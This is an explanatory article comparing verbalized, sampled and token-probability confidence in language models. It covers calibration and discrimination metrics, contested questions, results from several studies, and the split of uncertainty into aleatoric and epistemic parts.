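# Verbalized, sampled and token-probability confidence of language models on contested questions

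## The three kinds of confidence and what makes a question contested

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use this process to answer questions on subjects as different as treaty dates and the ethics of eating meat. An answer is more useful if it comes with an indication of how far to rely on it, which researchers call the model's confidence.

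Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways. The simplest is to ask the model to write its confidence next to its answer, such as "90%" or "fairly sure", which is called verbalized confidence. The second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which gives the sampling consistency. The third requires access to the model's internal numbers and uses token probability, the probability the model assigned to the tokens of the answer as it generated them.

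Researchers can use an answer key to judge which of the three confidence numbers works best on factual questions. Contested questions have no such key, because informed people disagree and there is no accepted answer. Verbalized, sampled and token-probability confidence often differ on these questions, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, is wrong. That depends largely on how each number is produced and what it is meant to measure.

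### Three numbers from one question

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, introduced verbalized confidence for a model's own answers. They gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. After answering "897" to "What is 952 – 55?", for example, the model stated its confidence as a number ("61%") or a word ("Medium"). GPT-3 could not do this well without training, so they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, each labelled with GPT-3's actual success rate on that type of problem. Neither the stated confidence nor the probability of the answer's tokens was better overall. On questions with several right answers, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 22.0%, against 37.4% for the token probabilities. On multiplication and division, the stated numbers did worse, with an error of 15.5% against 10.4%.

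Later models could state their confidence without such training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. Researchers can ask for both in one message (one stage) or ask for the probability in a follow-up message (two stages). Tian and colleagues also let models choose a phrase such as "Almost certain", which they converted to a number using a survey of how 123 people interpreted such phrases.

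For sampling consistency, the experimenter runs the prompt K times and counts. If $a_k$ is the answer from run k and $A^*$ is the most common answer, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = A^*],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With free-text answers somebody has to decide what counts as a match, since "Washington" and "George Washington" are the same answer. Tian and colleagues drew ten samples per question and left that decision to another language model. Semantic entropy takes the same idea further. It groups samples by meaning and computes $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ over the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of group c. The result is zero when every sample means the same thing, and it grows as the answers spread out.

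Token probability is easiest to read off a multiple-choice question. The model produces a raw score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *The Token Not Taken* (2026) the formula reads

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

with T the temperature, a setting the user controls. To get a confidence, one takes the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" and rescales them to sum to one.

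Token-probability confidence is harder to measure for a free-text answer. The answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so length alone can make an answer look doubtful. Ten tokens at 90% each have a combined probability of 35%. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean, which is 90% in this example. This doesn't address the objection from Lin and colleagues that token probabilities measure confidence in a particular string rather than in the claim it expresses. If a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each can have a low probability even when the model almost always asserts that claim.

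One popular method asks a model to judge its own answer and takes the confidence from its token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of the token for "true" P(True). Lin and colleagues had tried a similar score shortly before, but later studies usually cite Kadavath and colleagues for the method. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides P(True) by the sum of P(True) and P(False), which discards the probability assigned to other words. P(True) is a token probability, but it applies to the model's verdict on the answer rather than to the answer itself.

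Each of these numbers depends on the context as well as the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four datasets, the mean token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Comparisons of confidence signals should therefore report what text preceded the answer when each signal was measured. Kim and Kang also say that the stated confidence, the token probability and the correctness label must all refer to the same answer.

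### One answer or all of them

Verbalized confidence applies to a single answer. If a model picks option A and writes "95%", we can't tell how it would divide the other 5% among B, C and D. Token probabilities and sample counts are distributions over all the options. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reserves "confidence" for a score on one answer and "uncertainty" for the spread over all of them, and a model can be high on both.

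Asking a model about the missing options one at a time can produce percentages that do not form a distribution. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked about each option separately in four-option exam questions. For the chat version of Gemma 3 (4B), a small Google model, the stated percentage differed from the actual accuracy by 71 points on average over all the options. Only one option in four is right, so with a gap that large the four percentages must add up to far more than 100%.

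A model can also be asked for a verbalized distribution, in which it writes percentages for all options at once, usually as an estimate of how a group of people would answer. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked for output of the form "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%" and compared it with real survey results. Such a distribution may not match how the model itself answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It picked A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it wrote 70 and 30.

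### When counting samples recovers the token probability

Sampled confidence and token probability measure the same quantity when the answer is a single token, the temperature is 1, and the model answers without reasoning first. Each run is then a random draw from the softmax probabilities, so by the law of large numbers the share of runs that give "A" converges to the probability of "A". Any remaining gap is sampling noise, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, where $p$ is the probability of "A" and $K$ is the number of runs. If $p$ is 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with a hundred.

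Researchers use this identity as a shortcut. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) required models to begin each reply with a rating from 0 to 5, so one call gave the probabilities of all six digits, which the experimenters otherwise estimated from 50 repetitions. OpenAI's interface returned only the twenty most likely tokens, so a missing digit needed a stand-in value. The identity also helps to locate errors. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small model to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and found that it put a probability of 67.8% on heads. Sampling would reproduce that figure, so the error was in the model's probabilities and not in the sampling.

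Temperature is the first thing that can make sampled shares differ from the model's token probabilities. At a temperature of 1, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), the model uses its learned distribution without modification. Lower values sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. With two options at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 yields 69% and 31%, and a temperature of about 0.18 yields 90% and 10%. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that sampling at a temperature other than 1 is optimal for reproducing a distribution only if that distribution is uniform or fully deterministic, because rescaling doesn't change it in those two cases. Some settings also exclude unlikely tokens, which distorts the shares further. The effect of temperature can be modest in practice. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*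 (2026), a model had to name the single "best" album, and it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of samples at temperature 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0.

Reasoning before the answer does more damage. Write r for a chain of reasoning, q for the question and a for the answer. Then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r).$$

Repeated sampling estimates the left-hand side, because each run draws a fresh chain. The token probability from one run is only one factor on the right, the probability of the answer given the chain just written. Suppose 60% of chains end in "yes" and 40% in "no", and each chain makes its own conclusion nearly certain. The samples split 60/40, yet the token probability is close to 100% in every run. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this pattern in models that answer questions about images and calls it implicit answer conditioning.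 In one case, the probability of a wrong measurement (3 inches, where the truth was 2) rose steadily as the reasoning converged on it. Agreement between samples remained a much more reliable guide to errors.

Sampled confidence and token-probability confidence differ on longer answers for the reason Lin and colleagues gave. Arabi and colleagues write the probability of an outcome as the sum of the probabilities of every response that states it. Counting samples by meaning estimates this sum, while the probability of one string is only one term in it.

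Ordinary sampling repeats an identical prompt, so it cannot show whether the answer depends on the phrasing. A model can give the same answer in a hundred identical runs and still change it when the question is reworded. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) treats stability under rephrasings that preserve the meaning as a separate signal, perturbation consistency. Rewording also affects stated confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask about the same fixed answers, and the stated confidence shifted by 4 to 8 points on average.

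### What makes a confidence score good

Where an answer key exists, a confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so if a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which answers to double-check.

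The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so an answer with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. It measures calibration and discrimination together. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and adding ten points to every confidence does not change the AUROC.

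All three formulas need a label for each answer, right or wrong. On a contested question there is nothing to put in that slot.

### Three kinds of contested question

Questions lack a key for different reasons, and the reason decides what could stand in for one.

Some contested questions are matters of value or taste, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or which album is best. People can disagree about these without anyone being mistaken about the facts. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are true or false like any others, but they have not produced a set of answers that the rest of the profession accepts. Researchers can still measure opinion by surveying how many people give each answer.

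Others are judgement calls, where raters apply a shared standard to a particular case and disagree, for example about whether a comment is offensive or a reply is appropriate. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Such votes can serve as a substitute for an answer key, but a split vote doesn't prove that a question is contested. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), Arabic-speaking raters scored model replies for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. A reply to "Does God create evil?" received 1, 5 and 5, which the paper's analysis traces to real doctrinal dispute. A reply about the right age for a daughter to live with her boyfriend received 1, 1 and 5 because of a rater's error. The two sets of scores look similar, and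 telling them apart means separating spread that belongs to the question (aleatoric uncertainty) from spread that better knowledge would remove (epistemic uncertainty).

Open questions have an answer that nobody yet knows. They include forecasts and unsolved problems in science and mathematics. The answer may become known later, when the event happens or somebody finds a proof, and the model's earlier confidence can then be scored in the usual way.

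*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) draws some of these distinctions among 3,437 questions without definitive answers, which crowd workers wrote. Its "controversial" class (676 questions, including "How do you describe happiness?") covers value and taste, while "unsolved problem" (437) and "future unknown" (659) cover open questions. Many of the rest are more defective than contested, such as a question about the exact weight of a watermelon that doesn't specify which watermelon. The scheme has no class for judgement calls, perhaps because these come from labelling work rather than curiosity.

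### What the confidence is about

"I'm 90% sure" has an object, and on contested questions there are at least three candidates for it.

Confidence is most naturally understood as the chance that a claim is true. Lin and colleagues used it this way when they wrote that a person who thinks a vaccine is likely to be effective is expressing confidence about the vaccine. Kadavath and colleagues also describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world, but they explain it as whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world", meaning according to humans. That explanation works for trivia, where what is true and what people accept nearly always coincide, but on a contested question the two can differ.

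A second candidate is the share of people who hold the view. Meister and colleagues explicitly target this share, reasoning that a survey question has no single correct answer. Success is then measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Calculating it requires survey data instead of the answer key used for ECE.

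The remaining candidate is the model's own behaviour, meaning what it will answer if asked again. Kadavath and colleagues measured something close to this with P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and trained the model to predict the fraction that would be correct. They treat this as a question about the model, since different models know different things. But P(IK) still depends on an answer key, and they note the odd case of a model that is asked to name a composite integer up to 100 and could score about 0.75 by picking integers at random. A contested question has no answer key, so the model can only predict what it will answer.

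Token probability and sampling consistency measure a model's behaviour. They are evidence about truth or public opinion only to the extent that training has tied that behaviour to those things. A confidence number the model states is tied to them even more loosely, because it is also generated text, and what it refers to depends heavily on how the request is worded.

### A worked example

In an invented example, someone asks a model: "Does a four-day working week raise output per worker? (A) Yes (B) No". Asked for an answer and the probability that it is correct, the model writes "A, 95%". In 20 further runs at temperature 1, with a few sentences of reasoning before the letter, 18 (90%) end in A. When the model has to give the letter at once, the token "A" has a probability of 60%. The 35-point gap between the stated number and the token probability is plausible, since in *What Single-Prompt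 Accuracy Misses* (2026) stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence on the same items.

| Signal | As the chance that the claim is true | As the share of labour economists who would say yes | As what the model will answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, 95% | Fair odds of 19 to 1 on "yes" | 95 in 100 | A forecast of A in 95 of 100 new runs |
| Sampling consistency, 90% | Fair odds of 9 to 1 | 90 in 100 | The observed rate in runs with reasoning, give or take 7 points |
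| Token probability, 60% | Fair odds of 3 to 2 | 60 in 100 | The exact rate in runs without reasoning at temperature 1 |

The three figures conflict badly if they are read as probabilities that the answer is correct. Someone who would bet at 19 to 1 disagrees about working weeks with someone who would bet at 3 to 2. Nothing available today could show who is right. Even a decisive study would not settle it alone, since all three figures are compatible with "yes" turning out to be true, and calibration can only be measured over many such questions.

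The numbers also conflict if they are read as shares of economists, but a survey could resolve that conflict within weeks. If 60 in 100 economists said yes, the token probability would be exactly right and the stated number would be off by a total variation distance of 0.35. That would be an unfair test of the stated number, since the model was prompted for the probability that its answer was correct, with no mention of economists.

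The numbers barely conflict if we read them as predictions of the model's own answers. The 90% and the 60% are both right because they describe runs under different conditions, and the 95% is within the sampling error of the 90%.

If the question were instead whether a four-day week would be fairer to workers, and the numbers stayed the same, the survey and the further runs would be just as easy to carry out. The figures in the first column would still be odds, but no future study would settle whether a bet at those odds had won.

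## How far the three signals agree on factual questions

Experiments on factual questions mostly support the claim that stated, sampled and token-probability confidence can all tell right answers from wrong ones, but the three signals match only weakly from question to question. They can therefore disagree even when a question has a right answer. Telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't guarantee that the signals match, or the reverse. If two signals make their mistakes on different questions, both can rank answers fairly well and still disagree about many individual items.

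### Two early studies with opposite conclusions

Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer, because token probabilities were not available for the chat models they tested. Earlier work had found well-calibrated probabilities in models trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning chat models on human feedback, which rewards replies that people like, seemed to damage that calibration, so the researchers had reason to expect stated confidence to do well. On trivia, science questions and questions that invite common misconceptions, the stated numbers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were usually better calibrated than the sampled shares, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). There were exceptions for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

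Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, took a less favourable view of stated confidence. They tested five models on eight question sets, from school arithmetic to professional law. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, and their average AUROC ranged from 0.513 for GPT-3, which is close to guessing, to 0.627 for GPT-4. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, agreement among five samples had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. The gain was largest on arithmetic word problems (0.927 against 0.548), where wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers. Methods that read the model's internal probabilities only slightly outperformed stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in the comparison that Xiong and colleagues highlight.

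These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiong and colleagues also tried a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for several guesses with a probability for each. A single response to that prompt had an average ECE of 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for agreement among five samples, and was better calibrated on three of the five question sets. Its AUROC was worse, at 0.652 compared with 0.730. So with a good prompt, stated confidence was about as close to the model's accuracy as sampled confidence, but less useful for identifying wrong answers. Tian and colleagues' main result concerns calibration and Xiong and colleagues' clearest result concerns ranking, so both can be right.

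A model's stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems and stated 100% confidence on every one, which gave it an ECE of only 0.064.

### Thirty models, item by item

Both studies scored the signals against an answer key, so they don't show whether the signals match each other. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The eight classification tasks included general-knowledge exam questions, grammar judgements, paraphrase detection and reasoning about cause and effect. For each item, the model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers divided the rating by 10 and compared it with the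 token probability of the chosen option.

Besides calibration, they measured association and magnitude agreement. Association is the correlation between the two scores, which shows whether they rise and fall together from item to item. Magnitude agreement is how close the scores are when both are on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always stated half its token probability would have perfect association but poor magnitude agreement. If both scores stayed near 0.9 on every item, they would be close in magnitude but could easily be only weakly correlated.

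Stated and token confidence were weakly correlated across individual items, with an average correlation of 0.135. With a correlation of that size, one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other.

A correlation this low doesn't make either signal useless, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose that half the answers are right, that two signals each have an AUROC of 0.70, and that they have nothing in common except that both tend to be higher on right answers. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.70 puts the centres of the curves $d = 0.74$ standard deviations apart. The correlation between the signals is then

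$$r = \frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} \approx 0.12.$$

Two confidence scores can each be moderately informative about correctness and still be almost uncorrelated with each other. The observed average correlation between stated and token confidence is close to what a loose link to correctness alone would produce, so the two may share little else. The comparison is rough because real confidence scores bunch together and don't follow normal distributions.

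Correlations also varied widely around the average. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.82 on a task about combined concepts and −0.09 on cause and effect. With another prompt, these were 0.44 and 0.14. Correlations tended to be higher on easier tasks, although the trend across all eight tasks was not statistically reliable. One conspicuous exception was a task in which the model picks the humorous misspelling of a film title or an artist's name. Accuracy there was relatively low, but stated and token confidence agreed comparatively well, so agreement between two signals is weak evidence that an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues suspect that confidence followed how familiar the words looked, even when the model chose the wrong option.

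### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues also averaged each score for each combination of model, task and prompt, then correlated the averages. This gave a much higher correlation of 0.483, but it pools base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests. The correlation within each group was far lower. Instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both scores, which is enough to raise the correlation when the groups are pooled.

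| Measurement | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages | 0.261 | −0.005 |
| Correlation item by item | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Stated confidence and semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence and semantic entropy, CoQA | −0.03 | 0.08 |

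The opposite patterns in the top two rows are compatible. The correlation between averages measures whether stated confidence is higher for models and tasks with higher token probabilities, while the item-level correlation measures whether it is higher for questions with higher token probabilities within a task. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better on the item-level correlation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. However, their stated confidence was further from their token probabilities and clearly worse calibrated.

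Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to how little the scores vary. Instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities near 1 and stated scores near the top of the scale, which left little variation to correlate. They call stated confidence a lossy channel because if a model writes "9" for many different internal probabilities, readers can't recover the differences. In their regressions, more varied stated scores went with higher correlations but also with larger distances from the token probabilities, so variation can improve a ranking without putting the scores on the right scale.

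The last two rows of the table come from free-text tasks. The researchers drew five samples per question and compared the average stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversed so that a higher value meant more agreement between samples. The figures are averages over ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models. Stated confidence followed agreement moderately well in instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and hardly at all on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. The prompts may have contributed to the low figures, because their worked examples carried randomly chosen confidence scores. A model that imitates its examples closely, as base models tend to, would learn that the score is unrelated to the answer.

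The wording around a question also affected how closely stated confidence matched token probability. In three base models, praise placed before the task, such as calling the model a genius, raised average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10 and cut its correlation with token probability from 0.266 to 0.130. Criticism and irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Telling the models to make their ratings reflect their softmax probabilities did not significantly change either figure.

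### How measurement decides which signal wins

Token probability is just as sensitive to the way researchers measure it. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed, varied the text before it, and found that this could also change which signal looked better. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.568 for token probability read after a bare question and 0.757 for token probability read after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only changes that the confidence intervals supported. It also changed in 8 of 20 when Kim and Kang judged the signals by ECE.

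After a bare question, token probability was mostly too low, with a mean below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt, its mean was too high in all 20. The two errors happened to be about the same size, so average ECE was about 0.31 in both contexts and did not reflect the size of the change. Average ECE for stated confidence was 0.433.

Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word reply gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong.

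The results also depend on which answer is scored. Researchers sometimes score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own. When Kim and Kang did this after the original prompt, the mean token probability fell by more than half, to 0.273, but the AUROC rose slightly, to 0.783. The reference answer gets a high probability mainly when the model answers correctly, so its probability separates right from wrong cases well. However, this score is no use in practice, because calculating it requires the right answer.

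How answers are marked can affect the comparison. When Kim and Kang accepted only exact matches with the reference, the gap in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.181 if they read the token probability after a bare question, but by only 0.005 if they read it after the original prompt.

Kim and Kang found weaknesses in stated confidence with another test, in which they inserted an answer into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. On average, correct answers received only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer received less. On TriviaQA, correct answers received 7.4 points more, but the choice between two accepted forms of the same correct answer made a difference of 11.4 points. With the less favoured form, wrong answers received 1.9 points more than correct ones. These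 comparisons were difficult because the wrong answers were ones another model had actually given. When Kim and Kang inserted answers to unrelated questions, stated confidence averaged only 18%.

Published comparisons of the three signals don't follow a common procedure. Of the twelve that Kim and Kang reviewed, some took token probabilities or samples under a prompt that also asks for confidence, some used a prompt that doesn't, and some didn't fully specify the prompt. A finding that one signal beats another may therefore not hold under a different prompt.

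### All three signals on one small model

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of confidence on Llama 3.2 (3B), a small open model from Meta. The stated confidence comes from a single response. The sampling score is the average similarity in meaning among five answers. The token score is the probability of the whole answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset. A fourth method, CoCoA, multiplies a measure of doubt from the token probabilities by a measure of disagreement among ten samples. The table gives each method's AUROC, with the ECE in brackets, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

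| Question set | Accuracy and average stated confidence | Stated | Sampled | Token probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 78%, 90% | 0.646 (0.183) | – | 0.673 (0.203) | 0.687 (0.160) |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 87%, 98% | 0.573 (0.124) | 0.758 (0.149) | 0.836 (0.122) | 0.844 (0.062) |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 50%, 68% | 0.700 (0.309) | 0.793 (0.134) | 0.841 (0.147) | 0.841 (0.167) |
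| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 65%, 99% | 0.548 (0.335) | – | 0.838 (0.104) | 0.786 (0.081) |

Every method ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance, but stated confidence was the weakest on all four sets. It came close to the others only on the yes-or-no questions. Token probability ranked answers better than sampling on the two sets where the table has figures for both, while sampling was slightly better calibrated on trivia.

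Two features of the experiment weaken its comparisons. On TriviaQA, the model was right 50% of the time in the runs with stated confidence and 61% in the runs with token probabilities, so the methods did not all score the same answers. The ECE of the token score also depends on how the researchers rescaled that score, so it is weak evidence of whether the original probabilities were well calibrated.

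The signals contained some separate information. When Hobelsberger and colleagues weighted five stated confidence scores by whether the answers agreed, the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.736 on arithmetic and from 0.573 to 0.746 on SQuAD, but fell slightly on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues instead added stated confidence to a vote over 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting the votes by stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. The gain should have been very small if stated confidence only repeated what the samples already showed.

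### Stated confidence in stronger models

Studies that need token probabilities mostly use small open models, so their results may understate what larger models can do. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested only stated confidence, but on 15 commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered 200 unpublished four-option questions three times. Some were spatial puzzles or exact calculations, and others asked for a specific word in a well-known book. The rest could not be answered without direct prior access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

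Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, had the worst score at 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

Comparing a model's Brier score with the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy is more informative than comparing it with a random guesser's score. For a model that is right on a share $a$ of the questions, this constant score is $a(1-a)$. It is largest when $a$ is one half, so a model with middling accuracy can score worse than a random guesser even if its confidence is well calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, which gives a constant score of 0.182, and its varying confidence scored much better than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro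 was right 69% of the time and scored 0.213, almost exactly what it would have scored by always stating 69%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than its constant score of 0.247. Some strong models therefore state confidence that distinguishes well between questions, but not all recent commercial models do.

Stated confidence also remains too high or too low, depending on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. If accuracy falls by 30 points between an easy and a hard test but stated confidence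 falls by only 10, the same model can be underconfident on the easy test and overconfident on the hard one. Subtracting nine points from every stated number would correct the average but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

Michael and colleagues tested models' stated confidence on questions whose true odds they could calculate from mortality tables. Given a person's sex and current age, a model had to guess the age at which the person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

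On factual questions, each signal can usually rank right answers above wrong ones, but the signals have no common scale and agree only weakly on individual items. A stated confidence of 95% beside a token probability of 60%, or a correlation of about 0.1 between signals, would not be unusual on trivia. Finding either on opinion questions therefore does not show that disagreement among people makes the signals diverge. To show that, a study has to measure factual questions with the same models and prompts and find that the signals agree more closely there.

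## Why the signals fail when more than one answer is defensible

On factual questions, a model whose answers vary from sample to sample is usually less reliable than one that keeps giving the same answer. Sampling consistency, semantic entropy and token probability all rely on this link between variation and error, which depends on there being exactly one right answer. When several answers are acceptable, a well-informed model may give all of them, and its answers then vary for reasons other than ignorance.

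*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when spread in a model's answers is a sign of error. In one of its examples, the question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has a single answer, insulin. The question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several, including metformin and sulfonylureas. A model that divides its answers among several hormones on the first question is confused, but a model that divides them among several diabetes drugs on the second may know the subject well.

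### Splitting the total into two parts

The analysis compares two distributions over answers, after grouping answers with the same meaning. One is the model's own distribution, $p$, which researchers can estimate by sampling. The other is the true distribution, $p^*$, which gives each answer the probability it ought to have. If only one answer is right, $p^*$ puts 100% on it. If several are valid, $p^*$ is spread over them. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

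$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric, } H(p^*)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic, } \mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p)}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution. It does not depend on the model's distribution, so training cannot reduce it. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they differ more. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is the model's actual error, whether or not its output reveals it.

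*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) applies the same split to next-token prediction, where the aleatoric part is the unpredictability of the text itself. If people write "yes" after a question half the time and "no" the other half, a model that had learned everything it could would still give each word a probability of 50%.

### Why spread means error when one answer is right

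When a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log p(y^*)$, so the model's error depends only on the probability it assigns to $y^*$.

High spread must then mean high error. A distribution with high entropy cannot put much probability on any one answer, including the right one. With four possible answers, for example, a distribution with an entropy of at least 0.94 (using natural logarithms, as throughout this section) can give no answer more than 70%, and it reaches that limit when the other three get 10% each. Even if the most probable answer is right, the error is at least $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$. Tomov and colleagues prove the general version, in which a distribution with entropy of at least $\delta$ can give no answer a probability above $\alpha_\delta$, so the error is at least $-\log \alpha_\delta$.

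Low spread comes with a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confidently wrong. If entropy is below a threshold, the favourite answer has at least some probability $\gamma$. The error is small if the favourite is right, but at least $-\log(1-\gamma)$ if it is wrong. A model with a low average loss cannot make many errors that large. If $\bar L$ is its average loss over all questions, then

$$\Pr(\text{small error} \mid \text{low entropy}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(\text{low entropy})}.$$

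Suppose that a model's average loss is 0.5, and that it gives low-entropy answers to 70% of questions, putting at least 95% probability on its top answer each time. Each wrong low-entropy answer has a loss of at least $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. Such mistakes can therefore occur on at most 17% of all questions, so at least 76% of the low-entropy answers are right. This guarantee depends on the model's average loss on the questions being asked, and it becomes useless if that loss is high.

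### The same spread with and without error

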